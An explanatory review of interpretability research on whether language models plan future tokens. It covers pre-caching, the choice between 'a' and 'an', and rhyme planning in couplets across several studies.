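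Other researchers use multi-token prediction to speed up text generation, which normally takes one run of the model per token. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) do this without further training. They append placeholder vectors to the text and use the model's outputs at those positions as guesses for later tokens. The next run checks several guesses at once and keeps only those that match what the model would have written without them, so the output doesn't change. With Qwen3-32B, this produced 1.70 tokens per run on average and made generation 1.48 times as fast. But the placeholders can attend to the whole text, so the speed-up doesn't show how much a single hidden state contains.

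## Why the information is there and whether the model uses it

Future Lens shows that some later tokens can be decoded from a single hidden state. It doesn't claim that GPT-J plans, which would be a much stronger claim, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

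Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes, and set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later token causes the model to produce that token. The token must come at least two steps ahead (N=1 or later in *Future Lens*'s numbering). In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit it.

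Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and if deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without information about the capital.

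### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations for why a hidden state would contain information about later tokens when the model only has to predict the next one. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later positions, though it does not help the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information helps the current prediction and happens to help later ones too. For example, GPT-J may need to work out which city Madison Square Garden is in to predict "New". If so, the state at "in" identifies the city, and "York" can be decoded from it even though the model did not prepare for "York".

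Pre-caching is possible because later positions attend to earlier states. When a model predicts badly at position j, training adjusts how it computes the state at j, and also how it computed the earlier states that fed into the prediction. Wu and colleagues write the full training signal as a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss (the prediction error) at position j, and $\theta_i$ is the model's weights as used at position i. The terms with j greater than i train earlier states to be useful later. Myopic training removes them, leaving only the terms where i equals j. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training never shapes those states to help later predictions, so anything useful it finds there is breadcrumbs. The difference in loss between an ordinary model and a myopic one measures how much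 pre-caching helps.

Wu and colleagues first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In their task, the model receives a number and a switch at each position. It must output the number if the switch is off, or a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. The sine of the current number is never useful at the current position, but computing it there makes later sums much easier.

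Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this, and a linear probe could read the sine from the state after the first layer. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a normalised loss of 0.003. The myopic model had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model pre-cached even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of the values it stored in that case never became useful.

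The difference was small on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions. Access to earlier positions therefore reduced the loss by 2.05. Myopic training gave up 0.12 of that reduction, or about 6%, and kept the rest without pre-caching. But much of the reduction presumably comes from access to the earlier words themselves, so the 6% doesn't measure the share of information in a hidden state that is pre-cached.

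Another model was trained only to predict the next token, using past states from the fully trained ordinary GPT-2. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than ordinary GPT-2's. So preparing for later predictions seems to make ordinary GPT-2 only slightly worse at the current one.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew steadily from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because Wu and colleagues only fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models. The gap may partly reflect how hard it is for a large model to adjust when fine-tuning removes pre-caching it has already learned. GPT-J is about twice the size of the largest Pythia model tested, so it plausibly does some pre-caching, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

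Pre-caching is different from planning, though. The stored sines help with later outputs without representing any particular one. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" helps with the current prediction, so by these definitions it counts as breadcrumbs. A small gap between ordinary and myopic training is therefore not evidence against planning.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

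Choosing between "a" and "an" is a convenient test of whether a model plans one word ahead. The model has to choose the article before it writes the next word, but the right choice depends on the sound that word begins with.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the linear map from *Future Lens* to the choice between "a" and "an" in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kim and Lee first looked for a direction in each model's word vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They trained a classifier on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models, so the direction seems to track sound and not just spelling.

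They then fitted the map from the state where the model chooses the article to the last-layer state one position later (N=1). In the late layers, the word after the article, often a noun but sometimes an adjective, was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. The map did much worse on randomly chosen tokens. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 81.8% for articles and 45.1% for random tokens.

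To test whether this forecast affects the choice between "a" and "an", Kim and Lee ran the map in reverse, converting the vowel-sound direction into a direction in the state where the model chooses the article. They set the state's component along that direction to the average for the opposite article and let the model continue. At the best layer in each model, this flipped 84–90% of the choices.

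This large effect may have a simpler explanation. By the last layers, the state already contains the article the model is about to write. Since "an" almost always comes before a vowel sound, a map trained to predict the word after the article could use the article as a clue. Running that map in reverse would then partly recover the difference between "an" and "a", and steering along it would change the article directly, without using a forecast of the following word. The flips are consistent with this explanation because they occurred only in the final layers, later in the network than the forecast appeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through a probe and haven't identified the exact computation.

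Another of their experiments avoids the problem. They invented 500 word vectors, put each into a Chinese sentence, and had the models translate it into English, starting with "I saw". When they changed only the vowel-sound component of the invented word, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". This is good evidence that the sound of the coming word influences the choice of article. But the word was already in the prompt, so the models didn't have to work out which word would come next.

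Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the right article before a word they must work out from a description. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". They ran Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 458 descriptions, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the "an" cases are the informative ones. In those cases, the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an", and only models with 14 billion parameters or more chose "an" reliably, over 80% of the time.

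Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary models that break a layer's computation into many features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. At the word "is", they found active features for "accountant". When the model had correctly chosen "an", setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When the model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

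They also considered whether the "accountant" features might happen to point in the same direction as the output "an". When they froze the model's other features, so that the "accountant" features could only act on the output directly, the effects were much weaker. The influence must therefore run largely through intermediate features, such as ones that promote "an". Kim and Lee's steering result lacks this kind of check.

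Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, much as GPT-J might retrieve "New York" as a unit. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen used a second task, in which the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". They again found features for the coming number that affected the verb, and "is 1" is unlikely to be a stored phrase. Smaller models often computed the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

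At first sight, these results conflict. Kim and Lee found the forecast in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen's small models couldn't even choose "an". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, seem to side with the former. They asked questions with answers such as "elephant" or "whale", and added a vector at the question mark that pushed the model towards the other animal. The article changed along with the answer in all 23 models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. But the studies used different tasks and selected their cases differently:

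| Study | Task | Cases included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Lee | Continue Wikipedia text | Only those where the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the next word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Name the thing described | All, including those where the model chose the wrong article |
| Maar and colleagues | Answer a question, after seeing "a bicycle" and "an airplane" as sample answers | Questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly |

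Kim and Lee left out every case in which a small model gets the article wrong, and those cases are where Hanna and Ameisen found the difference between small and large models. Maar and colleagues chose easy questions and gave the models an example of each article. The results are compatible if small models can use the coming word when it is obvious, but only larger ones do so reliably. Hanna and Ameisen's data also suggest this. When the 4B and 8B models failed to write "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded.

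### Rhyming couplets

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word only one token away. In a rhyming couplet, the second line must end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so a model can benefit from preparing for that word several tokens ahead.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar and colleagues recount that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The Anthropic researchers found features for planned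 words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in open models. They trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the state at the line break, on average about eight tokens earlier. The probes did far better than on ordinary text at that distance, where they were no better than guessing common words. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme word was also much easier to predict from the state at the line break than from the state at the first word of the second line. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference between the two positions.

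To test whether the models use this information, they then took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They transplanted a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One successful transplant produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

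In Gemma-3-27B, layer-33 transplants at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes. Transplants at the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but their effect dropped sharply around layer 30, as transplants at the line break became more effective. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Transplanting only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes.

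In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, but transplants there had almost no effect at any layer. Transplants at the rhyme word still worked, redirecting up to 74% of the rhymes in Qwen and 86% in Llama. These models apparently attend to "fright" itself when producing the rhyme, and don't seem to depend on the rhyme information at the line break. That information may be there simply because the line break attended to the previous word.

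The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions of each, and the success rate at layer 33 in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Gemma also treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. This difference can't fully explain the effect, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way and didn't show it.

A failed transplant at the line break also doesn't prove that the state there is useless, since the model can still read the original rhyme word. Maar and colleagues found this redundancy even in Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to just the line break or just the rhyme word, and failed only when they blocked both.

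### What counts as a plan

Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that planning is universal in language models from 1 billion parameters up. In their couplet experiments, they added the average difference between states for two rhyme sounds at a single position. This changed the rhyme in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These measurements agree with Ma and Rui's on the models both groups tested, so the two groups disagree largely about what counts as a plan.

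Maar and colleagues count a representation at the rhyme word as a plan if changing it changes the later rhyme. But the state at "fright" has to represent the sound of "fright" anyway, because the model has just processed that word. Changing the state may amount to changing the word the model later attends to. Ma and Rui are stricter about location and test whether the model relies on the line break. Their test covers only the rhyme, though, so it can show forward planning but not backward planning.

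Maar and colleagues test for backward planning. They take a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove its last word and the first line, and let the model fill in the ending. If the model tends to choose a word with the original rhyme, the earlier words must have been leading up to it. All the models did this more often than chance. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

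Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test on Qwen-3 models and found little backward planning. They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which redirected about 40% of the rhymes in the larger models. They then removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the altered wording didn't seem to make that rhyme more likely. But this test may miss weak planning, because strong steering could force the rhyme regardless of the preceding words.

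The two findings fit together if these models adapt only the last few words of the line. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that the second line usually begins with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that signal the approaching line break cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" activates slightly earlier and helps produce the phrase "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues similarly found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward and mostly affect words near the end of the line. Preparing a few words ahead would be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test.

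Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward further planning. At every step, the model continues from the correct text rather than its own predictions. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one token. When a model trains on its own output, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its mistakes, so training may reward planning more.
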